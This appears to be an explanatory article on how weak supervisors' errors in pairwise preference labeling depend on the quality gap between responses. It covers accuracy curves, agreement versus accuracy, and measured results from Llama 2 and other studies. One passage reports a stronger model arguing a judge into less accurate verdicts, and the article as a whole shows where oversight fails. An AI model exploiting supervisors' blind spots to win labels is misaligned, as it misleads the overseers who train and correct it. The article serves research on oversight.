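# How weak supervisors' errors depend on the quality gap between the responses they compare

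## Weak supervisors, pairwise comparisons and the quality gap

A weak supervisor is a person or an AI model that judges the work of a model more capable than itself at the task. It usually reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use large numbers of these choices to train and evaluate language models, so the supervisor's mistakes can carry over into the models. How often it makes mistakes depends partly on the quality gap, which is the difference in true quality between the two responses. Almost anyone can tell a working answer from gibberish, but even an expert may be close to guessing when two competent answers differ in a single detail.

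### Why developers train on comparisons

For much of what people want from an AI model, nobody can write a formula that scores the result. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, faced this problem with simulated robots and video games. They wanted to teach behaviour that a person can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. So they showed people pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. Viewers could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. The robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human work. They asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

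The same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard stage in training chatbots. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the method also succeeded because both people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A judge can therefore be useful on work it could not have produced itself. This advantage presumably has a limit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human readers could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended or whether it is safe to run.

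Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight, though the term's meaning has shifted a little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, which concerns making good use of limited human attention, and a later one by Bowman and colleagues, which concerns systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from a more pessimistic version of the second, in which no single expert can check all of a superhuman system's output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists remedies including giving the weaker overseer more computing power and having several capable systems debate one another, but warns that these may not work on superhuman systems.

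The evidence for such remedies is mixed. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues had people talk with a language model before answering hard questions, and this simple strategy worked better than the researchers had expected. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the participants' own knowledge, which the model lacked, probably explained part of the success. That advantage shrinks as models improve. *Comprehension Audits* also reports finding no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the reliability of comparisons made without a protocol still matters.

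Developers also have a financial reason to use weak supervisors. Lambert notes that AI-generated feedback is far cheaper than human feedback, and a small judge is cheaper to run than a large one.

### From one label to a trained model

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the model writes two responses. Response A sorts the list and returns the middle element, with tidy comments and a friendly explanation. Response B also sorts the list, but it averages the two middle elements when the list has an even number of entries, and it includes no explanation. B is correct. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 4, A returns 3, but the median is 2.5. A labeler who tests both functions on a list of five numbers sees both work and picks A for its explanation.

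The developer now stores the prompt with A marked "chosen" and B marked "rejected". Labelers often grade their preference, such as on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", but according to Lambert, the most common practice is to discard the grade and keep only which response was preferred. Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. So a slight preference and an overwhelming one usually produce the same kind of record. The "chosen" label only marks one response as better than the other, and both may be wrong.

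From thousands of these records a developer can train a reward model, which is a language model with a small extra layer that gives any response a single score. Training pushes the score of each chosen response above the score of the rejected one, and the training objective depends only on the difference between the two scores. The reward model can then score responses that no labeler has seen. In the last step, the main model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version the main model started with.

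Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It works on the stored pairs themselves, and each training step raises the main model's probability of writing the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training. (In practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one further.)

By either route, the label on the median functions trains the model slightly toward well-explained code that breaks on lists of even length. One such label hardly matters, since labelers who ran the extra test would outvote it. But if most labelers skip the test, their labels consistently train the model in the wrong direction. The problem in weak-to-strong training, where a more capable model is trained on a less capable one's labels, is whether the stronger model would learn such errors from its labelers.

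### The quality gap and the capability gap

The capability gap is the difference in ability between the supervisor and the model it supervises, and the quality gap is the difference in quality between the two responses being compared. For a given supervisor, model and task, only the quality gap changes from one comparison to the next.

Suppose a chess beginner compares two winning moves from a program that could beat any grandmaster, and one move wins slightly sooner. The capability gap between the beginner and the program is enormous, but the quality gap between the moves is tiny. The beginner is probably guessing, and a wrong choice makes almost no difference. A professional translator might instead compare two translations from a model slightly better than she is, one faithful and the other missing every second paragraph. She will hardly ever choose wrongly, because the quality gap is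 large even though the capability gap is small.

The worrying case is when both gaps are large. If one of the program's two moves wins and the other loses by force twelve moves later, the quality gap has grown, but the beginner may see no more difference between the moves than before.

Research on oversight often varies the capability gap between supervisor and model. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues on how the probability of successful oversight depends on that gap. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which a model argued to a judge for one answer to a question. As the arguing model got stronger, judges agreed with it more often and became less accurate. Such results measure a judge's average success against a given model, but they don't show which comparisons the judge gets wrong. A supervisor that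 fails on 20% of pairs could be failing on pairs where the choice matters little or on pairs where it matters a lot.

### What stands in for true quality

Researchers need to measure the quality gap to relate it to errors, but nobody can observe the true quality of most responses. Experiments therefore use a proxy, and the choice of proxy can change the result.

Checkable correctness is the cleanest measure of the quality gap. In mathematics, for example, a developer can pair a right answer with a wrong one and know which should win. But correctness usually has only two values, so two right answers have a gap of zero even if one is far clearer. A check on the final answer also gives full marks to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Nor does the measure capture how easy the difference is to see. The two median functions are a full step apart on this scale but differ by one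 line of code.

A gold reward, the score from a larger reward model, gives a finer measure of the quality gap for any pair with little effort. But the larger model has typically learned from human comparisons too. If its labelers preferred long answers, the gold reward may also favor them, and a weak supervisor with the same bias will look more accurate than it is. The size of the gap is also suspect, because training fits a reward model's score differences to how reliably labelers preferred one response over the other. A small difference can mean that the two responses are about equally good or that the labelers could not tell which was better.

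Win rates compare models rather than individual responses. If model X beats model Y in 60% of comparisons, the distance from an even 50% serves as a proxy for the quality gap between their responses. This is an average, and very different situations can produce it. X might be slightly better on every prompt, with a judge who often misses the difference. Or X might be far better on a fifth of the prompts and equal to Y on the rest, which also gives 60% if X wins all of that fifth and half of the remainder. The first situation contains only close pairs, meaning pairs with a small quality gap, while the second contains some pairs with a very large gap. A win rate is also affected by the judge's errors.

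Some developers label responses as chosen or rejected according to which model wrote them. Lambert describes two open projects, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose chosen responses all came from a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and whose rejected responses all came from one with 0.6 billion. Because the larger model is about fifty times the size of the smaller one, its response is probably better in most pairs. If the two models were similar in strength, knowing which one wrote each response would tell developers very little about which response was better in any single pair.

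The remaining stand-in for the quality gap is the annotator's own grade, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". It needs the most care because the same person often supplies both the label and the estimate of the gap. Suppose two annotators compare pairs that each consist of a polished response that is wrong and a plain one that is right. Neither annotator can spot the error, and each independently picks the polished response 95% of the time and calls it significantly better. The reported gap is large and the two agree on about 90% of the pairs, but each is right on only 5%.

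In the data this looks like a success: a wide gap, and labels that other people confirm. The pairs that the annotators file as "slightly better", meanwhile, are those where they noticed little difference, which may include large differences in something they cannot judge. A grade of this kind measures confidence, how sure the annotator is, at least as much as quality. Confidence can grow without accuracy. In one of their experiments Recchia and colleagues had people research a language model's answers online, and afterwards the participants were more confident in the answers even where these were wrong. (They were judging single answers, not pairs, but a graded comparison draws on the same feeling of certainty.)

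### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the supervisor picks the response that is better by the reference standard. Agreement is the share in which two labelers pick the same response, right or wrong. Either measure can be higher than the other.

If two labelers are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.8 they agree 68% of the time, which is lower than their accuracy. They also agree 68% of the time at *p* = 0.2, so agreement alone doesn't show whether both are usually right or usually wrong. Labelers with the same blind spot make the same errors, so they can agree nearly 100% of the time at any level of accuracy.

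When the reference standard is itself a set of human labels, its errors can be mistaken for the supervisor's. In their reward-model experiments, Burns and colleagues used human comparisons from the training of ChatGPT as ground truth, so "accuracy" there means agreement with those labelers. Suppose such a reference is right on 60% of close pairs and 95% of pairs with a large quality gap. A supervisor that made no errors would then score 60% and 95%, and would seem to struggle with close pairs even though all the errors are in the reference.

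Christiano and colleagues could separate accuracy from agreement because their games and robot tasks have built-in scores. They compared human labels with labels from an automatic judge that always favoured the clip with the higher score. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the automatic judge's or slightly worse, and often matched what the judge achieved with 40% fewer labels. The possible causes they list include human error, which lowers accuracy, and inconsistency between contractors, which lowers agreement. On one walking task, human labels did better than the judge's perfectly accurate ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour a robot that stayed upright, which gave the robot a more helpful signal to learn from.

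### Close pairs and the cost of an error

One optimistic hypothesis is that weak supervisors err mainly when the two responses are almost equally good, so their wrong labels do little harm. When the quality gap is large and an error would do more harm, the better response would be obvious even to a weak supervisor. If this is true, a developer could tolerate a high error rate.

A weak supervisor could make most of its errors on close pairs and still do most of its damage on pairs with a wide quality gap. For example, on a quality scale from 0 to 10, a supervisor might judge 100 pairs with a gap of 0.2 and get 40% wrong, then judge 100 pairs with a gap of 6 and get 5% wrong. It makes eight times as many errors on the close pairs, but those errors lose 8 points of quality in total, while its errors on the wide pairs lose 30. Whether the supervisor is safe to use depends on how fast its error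 rate falls as the gap grows, and on whether it falls at all when the responses differ in something the supervisor cannot see.

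## How the chance of an error depends on the gap

The supervisor in the last example got 40% of pairs wrong at a gap of 0.2 and 5% wrong at a gap of 6. To estimate its error rate at other gaps, such as 1 or 20, researchers assume an accuracy curve, which gives the probability of a correct label at every gap. The curves from four models of error differ most in how often the supervisor is wrong on close pairs and whether errors eventually disappear on wide ones.

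### Impressions that fluctuate

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone tried to explain why a person who compares the same two handwriting samples twice may choose differently the second time. He supposed that each look at a sample produces an impression of its quality, and that these impressions follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around the sample's usual value. The judge picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment, and errs when that happens to be the worse sample.

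The probability of a correct choice is then Φ(gap / *s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. If the individual impressions have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlation *r*, then *s*² = *s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r s*₁*s*₂. In Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are equal and the correlation is zero, so a gap equal to *s*₁ gives 76% accuracy.

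The correlation matters because a judge in a generous mood overrates both samples, and the shared error cancels out when the judge compares them. With *r* = 0.5, the same gap gives 84%. This may be one reason people compare more consistently than they score.

When two responses are close in quality, Thurstone's judge does little better than chance but never worse, because even a tiny gap makes the better response slightly more likely to be chosen. This holds only if the judge's usual impression of a response tracks its true quality, which a bias toward length or position would prevent.

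### The logistic curve

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. According to Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, Zermelo had already proposed it for chess in 1929. Each item has a positive "worth", and the chance of choosing an item over its rival is its share of their combined worth. An item worth 3 beats an item worth 1 in 75% of comparisons. If quality is the logarithm of worth, the formula becomes

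P(correct) = σ(β × gap), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

β is the labeler's sensitivity to the gap. At β = 0, every label is a random guess, and as β grows, the labeler's accuracy approaches 100%. A labeler with β = 0.5 is right about 53% of the time at a gap of 0.2, 62% at a gap of 1 and 82% at a gap of 3. A labeler with β = 2 is right about 60%, 88% and 99.8% of the time at the same gaps. When the gap is small, the chance of a correct label is approximately ½ + β × gap / 4, so halving the gap roughly halves the labeler's advantage over guessing.

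In this formula, the chance of an error depends only on the product of β and the gap. A labeler with β = 0.5 facing a gap of 4 and one with β = 2 facing a gap of 1 are both right 88% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the labels alone whether a labeler has a low β and compared responses with large gaps, or has a high β and compared responses with small ones.

Bradley reports that the normal and logistic curves give very similar results in practice, citing a comparison that used test data on typewriter carbon paper. But the curves give very different error rates where errors are rare. If they match in the middle, for β = 2 and a gap of 3, the logistic curve gives about one error in 400 labels, while the normal curve gives about one in 4,700. Both curves could fit a modest set of labels equally well, leaving the error rate on pairs with a wide gap uncertain by a factor of ten.

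*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone curves from annotators who never change their minds. Each annotator sees a response's true quality plus a personal deviation that is fixed for that response, and the randomness comes from which annotator is chosen. A logistic distribution for the difference between an annotator's two deviations gives the Bradley-Terry curve, and a normal distribution gives Thurstone's. On this reading, asking the same annotator again only repeats the first answer, but a majority vote among different annotators can reduce errors. If each is independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 68% of the time and a majority vote of 101 about 98%.

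The logistic curve also limits the average quality lost on a comparison, which is the gap times the chance of an error. This loss is small on close pairs, where choosing the worse response loses little quality, and on pairs with a very wide gap, where errors are very rare. It peaks at a gap of about 1.28/β, where it equals about 0.28/β. For β = 0.5, the peak is at a gap of about 2.6, with an average loss of 0.56. For β = 2, it is at about 0.64, with an average loss of 0.14. If real supervisors followed this curve, the optimistic hypothesis about weak supervision would be roughly right, though a supervisor with a low β would lose the most quality on pairs that are not especially close.

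### Errors on easy pairs

The supervisor from the last section doesn't fit the logistic model. A sensitivity of 2 gives the supervisor's 40% error rate at a gap of 0.2, but at a gap of 6 it gives about six wrong labels per million, far below the supervisor's 5%.

Lapses could account for the difference. A labeler sometimes looks away, misreads the instructions or clicks the wrong button, whatever the gap. If this happens on a fraction λ of comparisons and the label is then a coin flip, accuracy is

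P(correct) = (1 − λ) × σ(β × gap) + λ/2.

This squeezes the curve vertically, as *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* describes for experiments on perception, and lowers its ceiling to 1 − λ/2. Christiano and colleagues assumed a λ of 10% when they fitted rewards to human choices, because they expected some errors however large the difference in reward. With that λ and β = 2, the error rate is 41% at a gap of 0.2 and 5% at a gap of 6, almost exactly the same as the error rates of the supervisor in the example.

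Allowing for lapses also keeps one careless label from distorting a reward model. Training penalizes the model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded label. If that probability was six in a million, the penalty is 12, and the easiest way to reduce it is to move the two responses' scores closer together. If the model assumes a 10% lapse rate, no label has a probability below 5%, so the penalty never exceeds 3.

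Lapses hardly matter on close pairs, because a labeler who is already nearly guessing loses little by guessing outright. On wide pairs, lapses let the average loss grow without limit, because the error rate stays at λ/2 while the quality lost per error grows with the gap. With λ = 10%, the average loss at a gap of 20 is one point of quality.

A simulated judge's maximum accuracy also depends on how it answers when it lapses. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a 10% lapse rate limits accuracy to 95%, because half of the random answers are right. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a test suite for learning from comparisons, includes a judge that chooses the worse clip on 10% of pairs, which limits its accuracy to 90%. Lee and colleagues found that two learning algorithms that did fairly well on correct labels often did poorly with this *B-Pref* judge, and also with one that followed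 the logistic curve.

Lapse rates are hard to measure because, as *Psychophysical measurements in children* points out, a single wrong answer doesn't reveal its cause. Experimenters therefore look at where the whole curve levels off, or mix in "catch trials" that are too easy to fail by misperception. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* warns that errors on the easiest items in a test may only mean that the items weren't easy enough. For example, a labeler with β = 0.5 and no lapses is wrong 18% of the time at a gap of 3 but less than 1% of the time at a gap of 10, so if the test stops at a gap of 3, those errors could be mistaken for lapses.

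### A threshold

*Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses a threshold δ instead of probabilities. A comparison is correct if the two items differ by more than δ, and unpredictable if they differ by less. The idea goes back to the "just noticeable difference" of nineteenth-century psychology, the smallest difference between two weights or brightnesses that a person can reliably detect.

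Thurstone instead attributed that difference to judges' inconsistency from one occasion to the next, which suggests a smooth curve with a conventional cut-off somewhere along it. The smooth curve probably describes people better, but the threshold model allows for a possibility that the other models exclude, which is that answers on close pairs may be consistently wrong rather than random. *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (2016) lets an adversary choose the answers within the threshold. Collecting more labels on a close pair then need not help, whereas under the logistic model enough independent labels eventually settle any pair.

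A single error in this model favours an item that is at most δ worse than the other, but small errors can add up. Ajtai and colleagues give the example of a list in exactly the wrong order, with neighbouring items δ apart. A sorting method that compares only neighbours may get a wrong answer every time and leave the list as it was, with the worst item at the top. Comparing every item with every other and ranking them by number of wins avoids this. If *x* is more than 2δ better than *y*, then *x* beats *y* and everything that *y* beats, so *x* must finish higher. No deterministic method can guarantee an error smaller than 2δ.

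The curves give these accuracies, with the normal curve scaled to match the logistic one in the middle:

| Model | Gap 0.2 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 | Gap 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, β = 0.5 | 53% | 62% | 82% | 99.3% |
| Logistic, β = 2 | 60% | 88% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| Normal, matched to β = 2 | 59% | 88% | 99.98% | almost 100% |
| Logistic, β = 2, 10% lapses | 59% | 84% | 95% | 95% |
| Threshold, δ = 0.5 | anything from 0% to 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

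Some designs let the labeler call a close pair a tie instead of choosing a winner. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that called a tie whenever two clips' rewards differed by less than a set amount. On the hard task of teaching a four-legged robot to walk, these labels were more useful than those of a perfect judge that chose a winner for every pair.

### Overall accuracy is an average over gaps

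Developers usually report a labeler's accuracy as a single number, which is the accuracy curve averaged over the gaps in the test set. It therefore depends on the pairs as much as on the labeler, and a weaker labeler can score higher than a better one if its pairs have wider gaps. Suppose the weak labeler with β = 0.5 works on pairs with a gap of 3 and scores 82%, while the better one with β = 2 works on pairs with a gap of 0.2 and scores 60%. If both label the same set, half with a gap of 3 and half with a gap of 0.2, the weak one scores 67% and the better one 80%.

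Testing two labelers on the same pairs doesn't always settle which is better, because their accuracy curves can cross. At a gap of 1, a careful labeler with β = 1 and no lapses is right 73% of the time, while a sharper labeler with β = 2 who lapses on 10% of pairs is right 84% of the time. At a gap of 5, the careful labeler is right 99% of the time and the sharper one 95%. A test set full of close pairs therefore favors the sharper labeler, even if the careful one would prevent more harm.

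*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for models trained with variants of DPO. The gap between two responses was the difference between the scores that several language models had given them. One variant beat the nearest baseline by about 8 percentage points in overall accuracy, but it got more of the narrow pairs right and fewer of the wide ones. A second variant, trained on data with more wide pairs, was less accurate overall but tracked the size of the gaps better. Chittepu and colleagues warn that a model's own writing can get worse when it gains accuracy on weak preferences but loses it on strong ones.

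Because accuracy is averaged over gaps, a developer can also improve labels by widening the gaps, without improving the labeler. Sun and colleagues consider the case where one model writes both responses and their quality is normally distributed around the prompt's average. They calculate that a tenfold increase in the variance of quality raises average accuracy from about 67% to 84%. Making the labeler about 3.2 times as sensitive would have the same effect, because accuracy depends only on the labeler's sensitivity, β, multiplied by the gap.

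### Comparing responses to different prompts

Comparing answers to different questions can give more varied pairs. Suppose a model's two answers to an easy question have qualities of 7 and 7.2, and its two answers to a hard one have qualities of 3 and 3.2. The gap within each question is 0.2, and a labeler with β = 2 is right 60% of the time. An answer to the easy question is better than an answer to the hard one by about 4, so the labeler almost never errs when comparing them.

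Sun and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the quality of responses to each prompt follows a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, and that only the center and width of this distribution vary between prompts. They also assume that the accuracy curve is smooth, rising and concave, meaning that each equal increase in the gap adds less accuracy than the one before. Under these assumptions, randomly chosen cross-prompt pairs get labels at least as accurate, on average, as same-prompt pairs.

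The proof has two parts. First, any difference between two prompts' average quality tends to widen the gaps, which can only help. The second part deals with prompts whose responses vary by different amounts. If the spreads are 1 and 3, the differences between same-prompt responses have spreads of about 1.4 and 4.2, which average 2.8. A cross-prompt difference has a spread of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. Because the curve is concave, mixing narrow and wide pairs yields less accuracy than a uniform set with the average spread, so the cross-prompt pairs win again. (This step treats the difference between two draws as a rescaled single draw, which is exact for normal distributions but not for every distribution the theorem names.)

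The logistic and normal curves are concave for positive gaps, with or without lapses. The threshold curve jumps, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The result can fail for this curve if, for example, all prompts have the same average quality, half get identical responses, and the other half get varied responses that only occasionally differ by more than δ. Pairing a varied response with one of the identical ones narrows the difference, so fewer pairs exceed the threshold than when both responses are to the same prompt.

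Sun and colleagues also tested the idea with a gold reward model as the labeler, adding errors according to the logistic curve. Across six language models and two datasets, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs were better at picking good responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The gain was largest when the same-prompt pairs were the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, and it shrank when they were the best and the worst. Randomly drawn pairs had gaps similar to the middle-ranked pairs, so the problem of similar responses is probably common.

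These experiments assume that the labeler is equally sensitive across prompts. A person comparing a poem with a proof may well have a lower β, which would reduce the benefit. More accurate labels are also not always more informative. In the example above, the cross-prompt label mostly reflects that one question was easier, and a developer who wants to know which of two answers to give still needs to detect the difference of 0.2 between them. Sun and colleagues' own analysis of reward estimates supports using pairs that are relatively close in quality, because labels with accuracy near 100% reveal little about the size of the gap.

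### From accuracy to agreement

These curves all describe accuracy, but without a reference standard a developer can observe only how often labelers agree. Two labelers who err independently agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², the formula from the last section, which is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong.

As the quality gap narrows, agreement between labelers falls toward 50% faster than accuracy does. On a close pair where two labelers are each right 60% of the time, they agree only 52% of the time, so labels that look like pure noise may still contain information that averaging could recover.

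A developer can invert the formula to estimate accuracy from agreement, assuming labelers are right more often than wrong. This estimate is too high when the gaps vary. For example, if two independent labelers with β = 2 judge a set in which half the pairs have a gap of 0.2 and half have a gap of 3, their average accuracy is 80%. They agree on 52% of the close pairs and nearly all of the wide ones, or 76% overall. For 76% agreement, the inverted formula gives an accuracy of 86%.

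Shared errors inflate the estimate further. If the two labelers' errors have correlation *c*, agreement rises by 2*c* × *p*(1 − *p*). Two labelers who are each 80% accurate, with *c* = 0.5, agree 84% of the time, but the formula for independent labelers gives an accuracy of 91%. Adding more labelers who make the same errors doesn't help, because the majority vote repeats those errors.

Low agreement can also mislead. Bradley describes two judges who tasted pork from pigs on three diets. One chose the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons and the other in 7 of 10. Together they chose it in 8 of 20, and the pooled results make the three diets look much alike. A developer who saw only those results might conclude that the roasts were close in quality or the judges insensitive, when the judges had different tastes.

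Thurstone saw both difficulties. He thought his model could safely be applied to a group unless prejudices for or against some feature of the samples divided the group. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he noted that the proportions in his law count similar judgments, not correct ones, since qualities like excellence may have no objective measure to check against. A curve fitted to such judgments shows how reliably people perceive a difference, but it will fit just as well if they all perceive that difference the wrong way round.

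## Measured accuracy and agreement at different gaps

When several research groups sorted real comparisons by quality gap, the judges in each case did better on wide gaps than on narrow ones, though how much better varied widely. One reward model matched its human labelers on 94% of the pairs they considered furthest apart, while a current language model comparing molecules was right on only about 65% of the pairs with the widest measured gaps. The results also depend on who decided how wide each gap was.

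### Llama 2's reward models

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracy at four levels of the quality gap for the reward models used to train Meta's chatbot. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the chatbot, and rated their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta trained one reward model mainly for helpfulness and another mainly for safety, and held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gave the annotator's choice the higher score, so it measures agreement with the one annotator who judged each pair.

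| Reward model | Test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |

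Small rated gaps were common. Annotators must have given the largest gap rating to at most a third of the helpfulness test pairs, since a larger share would have put the helpfulness model's overall accuracy above the measured 63.2%.

These figures allow a rough test of the hope that errors fall mostly where they do little harm. From the bottom grade to the top one, the helpfulness model's error rate on its own test set fell from 45.3% to 19.3%, a factor of 2.3. So if "significantly better" pairs have more than 2.3 times the gap of "negligibly better" ones, which seems very likely, the model loses more quality on a typical wide pair than on a typical close one. (Some of these "errors" are presumably the annotators' own.)

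The error rate of Meta's safety model on its own test set fell by a factor of nearly eight as the quality gap between responses widened. Part of that drop may have occurred because Meta left out of the data comparisons in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

### A safety model judging helpfulness

When the safety model scored the helpfulness pairs, it was working outside its specialty, much as a weak supervisor does. Its accuracy still rose with the gap, but reached only 64.6% on the pairs that annotators considered furthest apart.

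The safety model was less accurate than the helpfulness model by 16 percentage points on "significantly better" pairs, 10 on "better", 7 on "slightly better" and 2.5 on "negligibly better". Both models were close to chance on the closest pairs, so their accuracy could differ little there. A developer who tested them only on such pairs would think them about equally good, and would miss that the safety model makes almost twice as many errors on "significantly better" pairs, where errors matter most.

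The logistic curve from the last section fits this pattern quite well. Under that curve, the natural log of the odds of a correct label equals β × gap, where β is the model's sensitivity. Dividing one model's log-odds by the other's at the same grade therefore gives the ratio of their sensitivities, whatever the gap is. From the top grade to the bottom, the safety model's sensitivity works out to 42%, 41%, 34% and 47% of the helpfulness model's. These figures are rough because each grade covers a range of gaps, but a single β of around 40% of the helpfulness model's would explain most of the safety model's shortfall.

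If that explanation is right, the safety model would eventually become reliable, but it would reach 95% accuracy only when the gap was so wide that the helpfulness model erred about once in a thousand comparisons. It's also possible that the safety model's accuracy would level off well before that, because it can't detect some of what makes an answer helpful. Four verbal grades aren't enough to tell which is true.

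The helpfulness model did much better outside its own specialty. On the widest safety pairs it scored 89.9%, only 4.4 points behind the safety model. This is probably because a sizeable share of its training data was safety comparisons, while only 10% of the safety model's was helpfulness comparisons. So the claim that weak supervisors are reliable on clear differences holds fairly well for the helpfulness model but badly for the safety model. A supervisor with little training on a subject may misjudge differences that are clear to the annotator.

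### When the labeler also rates the gap

In Meta's data, the same annotator chose between the responses and rated the quality gap. These ratings partly reflect the annotator's confidence, so accuracy appears to rise faster with the gap than it really does.

Suppose every pair in a test set has the same true gap. As in Thurstone's model, the annotator's impression of the difference varies, with an average of 1 in favor of the better response and a standard deviation of 1. She picks the better response 84% of the time. She writes "significantly better" whenever the difference seems larger than 1.5 in either direction, which happens on 31% of pairs. Her choice is right on 98% of those pairs and 78% of the rest.

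A supervisor that never made an error would therefore match her labels 98% of the time in the top grade and 78% below it. Its accuracy would appear to rise by 20 points as the gap widened, even though every pair has the same gap. Meta's pairs did vary in quality, so some of the rise in its results is real, but nobody can tell from the grades how much.

Meta's training method probably steepened the trend further. The training objective pushed the model to score two responses further apart when the annotator had given a higher grade, and Touvron and colleagues found that this helped the helpfulness model most on the more distinct pairs. The model also learned from annotators like the ones who labeled the test set, so any biases it learned from them would have raised its measured accuracy. GPT-4, which had no such training, matched the annotators on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs, fewer than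 Meta's model did, but that may only be because it had not learned the annotators' preferences.

Gaps reported by a language-model judge have a similar problem. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared one such judge with a human rater on 20 pairs of code samples. Each pair contained the raw output of a decompiler, which reconstructs source code from finished software, and a version cleaned up by a language model. Both raters almost always preferred the cleaned-up version, but the gap between the judge's scores was 2.8 times as wide as the human's. With only one human rater, it's unclear whose gap was closer to the truth. But someone who sorted these pairs by the judge's scores would count more of them as clearly different than someone who used the human's.

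### Asking the same people twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people make the same choices on another day, which *Llama 2* does not show for its annotators. Participants judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, the same model had written both answers, one with access to personal details the participant had supplied and one without. After three days, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

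The ten people who made the choices preferred the same answer again on 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had originally called one answer "much better", and on 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called one "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" counted as a change. The 15-point difference could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 22 points even before accounting for the small number of people.

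Even if the difference is real, the "much better" pairs may not have had wider gaps. The imaginary annotator above, whose pairs all had the same gap, would repeat 83% of her "significantly better" choices and 69% of the others, a difference of 14 points, which is almost the same as in the study. A strong first impression is more likely to favor the better response, so it is more likely to recur, even when the gap is no wider than usual.

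The repeat rates also limit how well any judge could do. If a person's two choices are independent, a repeat rate of 73.9% means she picks her usual favorite about 85% of the time. Even a judge who knew every participant's usual preference would then match only about 85% of the "much better" labels.

Existing judges fell well short of that. The researchers' main tests used only the 291 pairs with clear preferences, because slight preferences had proved so inconsistent. On these pairs, a language model given the participant's personal details matched the participant's choice 59.6% of the time, and ready-made reward models averaged 58.8%. The participants saw a large difference between the answers, but the automatic judges often failed to detect it or preferred the other answer. A reward model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%.

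### Gaps between whole models

The quality gap can be measured between the models that wrote the responses, so that the labeler doesn't have to rate it. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had six chatbots answer 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers. For each pair of chatbots, the researchers plotted the difference in win rates against the rate at which GPT-4 and the human voters agreed. Agreement rose from 70% for the most evenly matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most lopsided.

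Agreement reaches the high end of this range partly because GPT-4 and the human voters both favor the same chatbot on most questions. If both give it 95% of their votes, they can disagree on at most 10% of the questions, even if they never favor the weaker chatbot on the same question. Near-perfect agreement on lopsided pairs therefore shows that both recognized the stronger chatbot, but not that either could tell when the weaker one had written the better answer.

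Agreement at the smallest gaps is more informative. When two chatbots each win about half the votes, judges whose choices had nothing to do with the particular answers would agree 50% of the time. GPT-4 and the human voters agreed 70% of the time, so they were responding to some of the same features, which may have been quality or a shared bias. Because win rates are averages, some of these comparisons had larger gaps.

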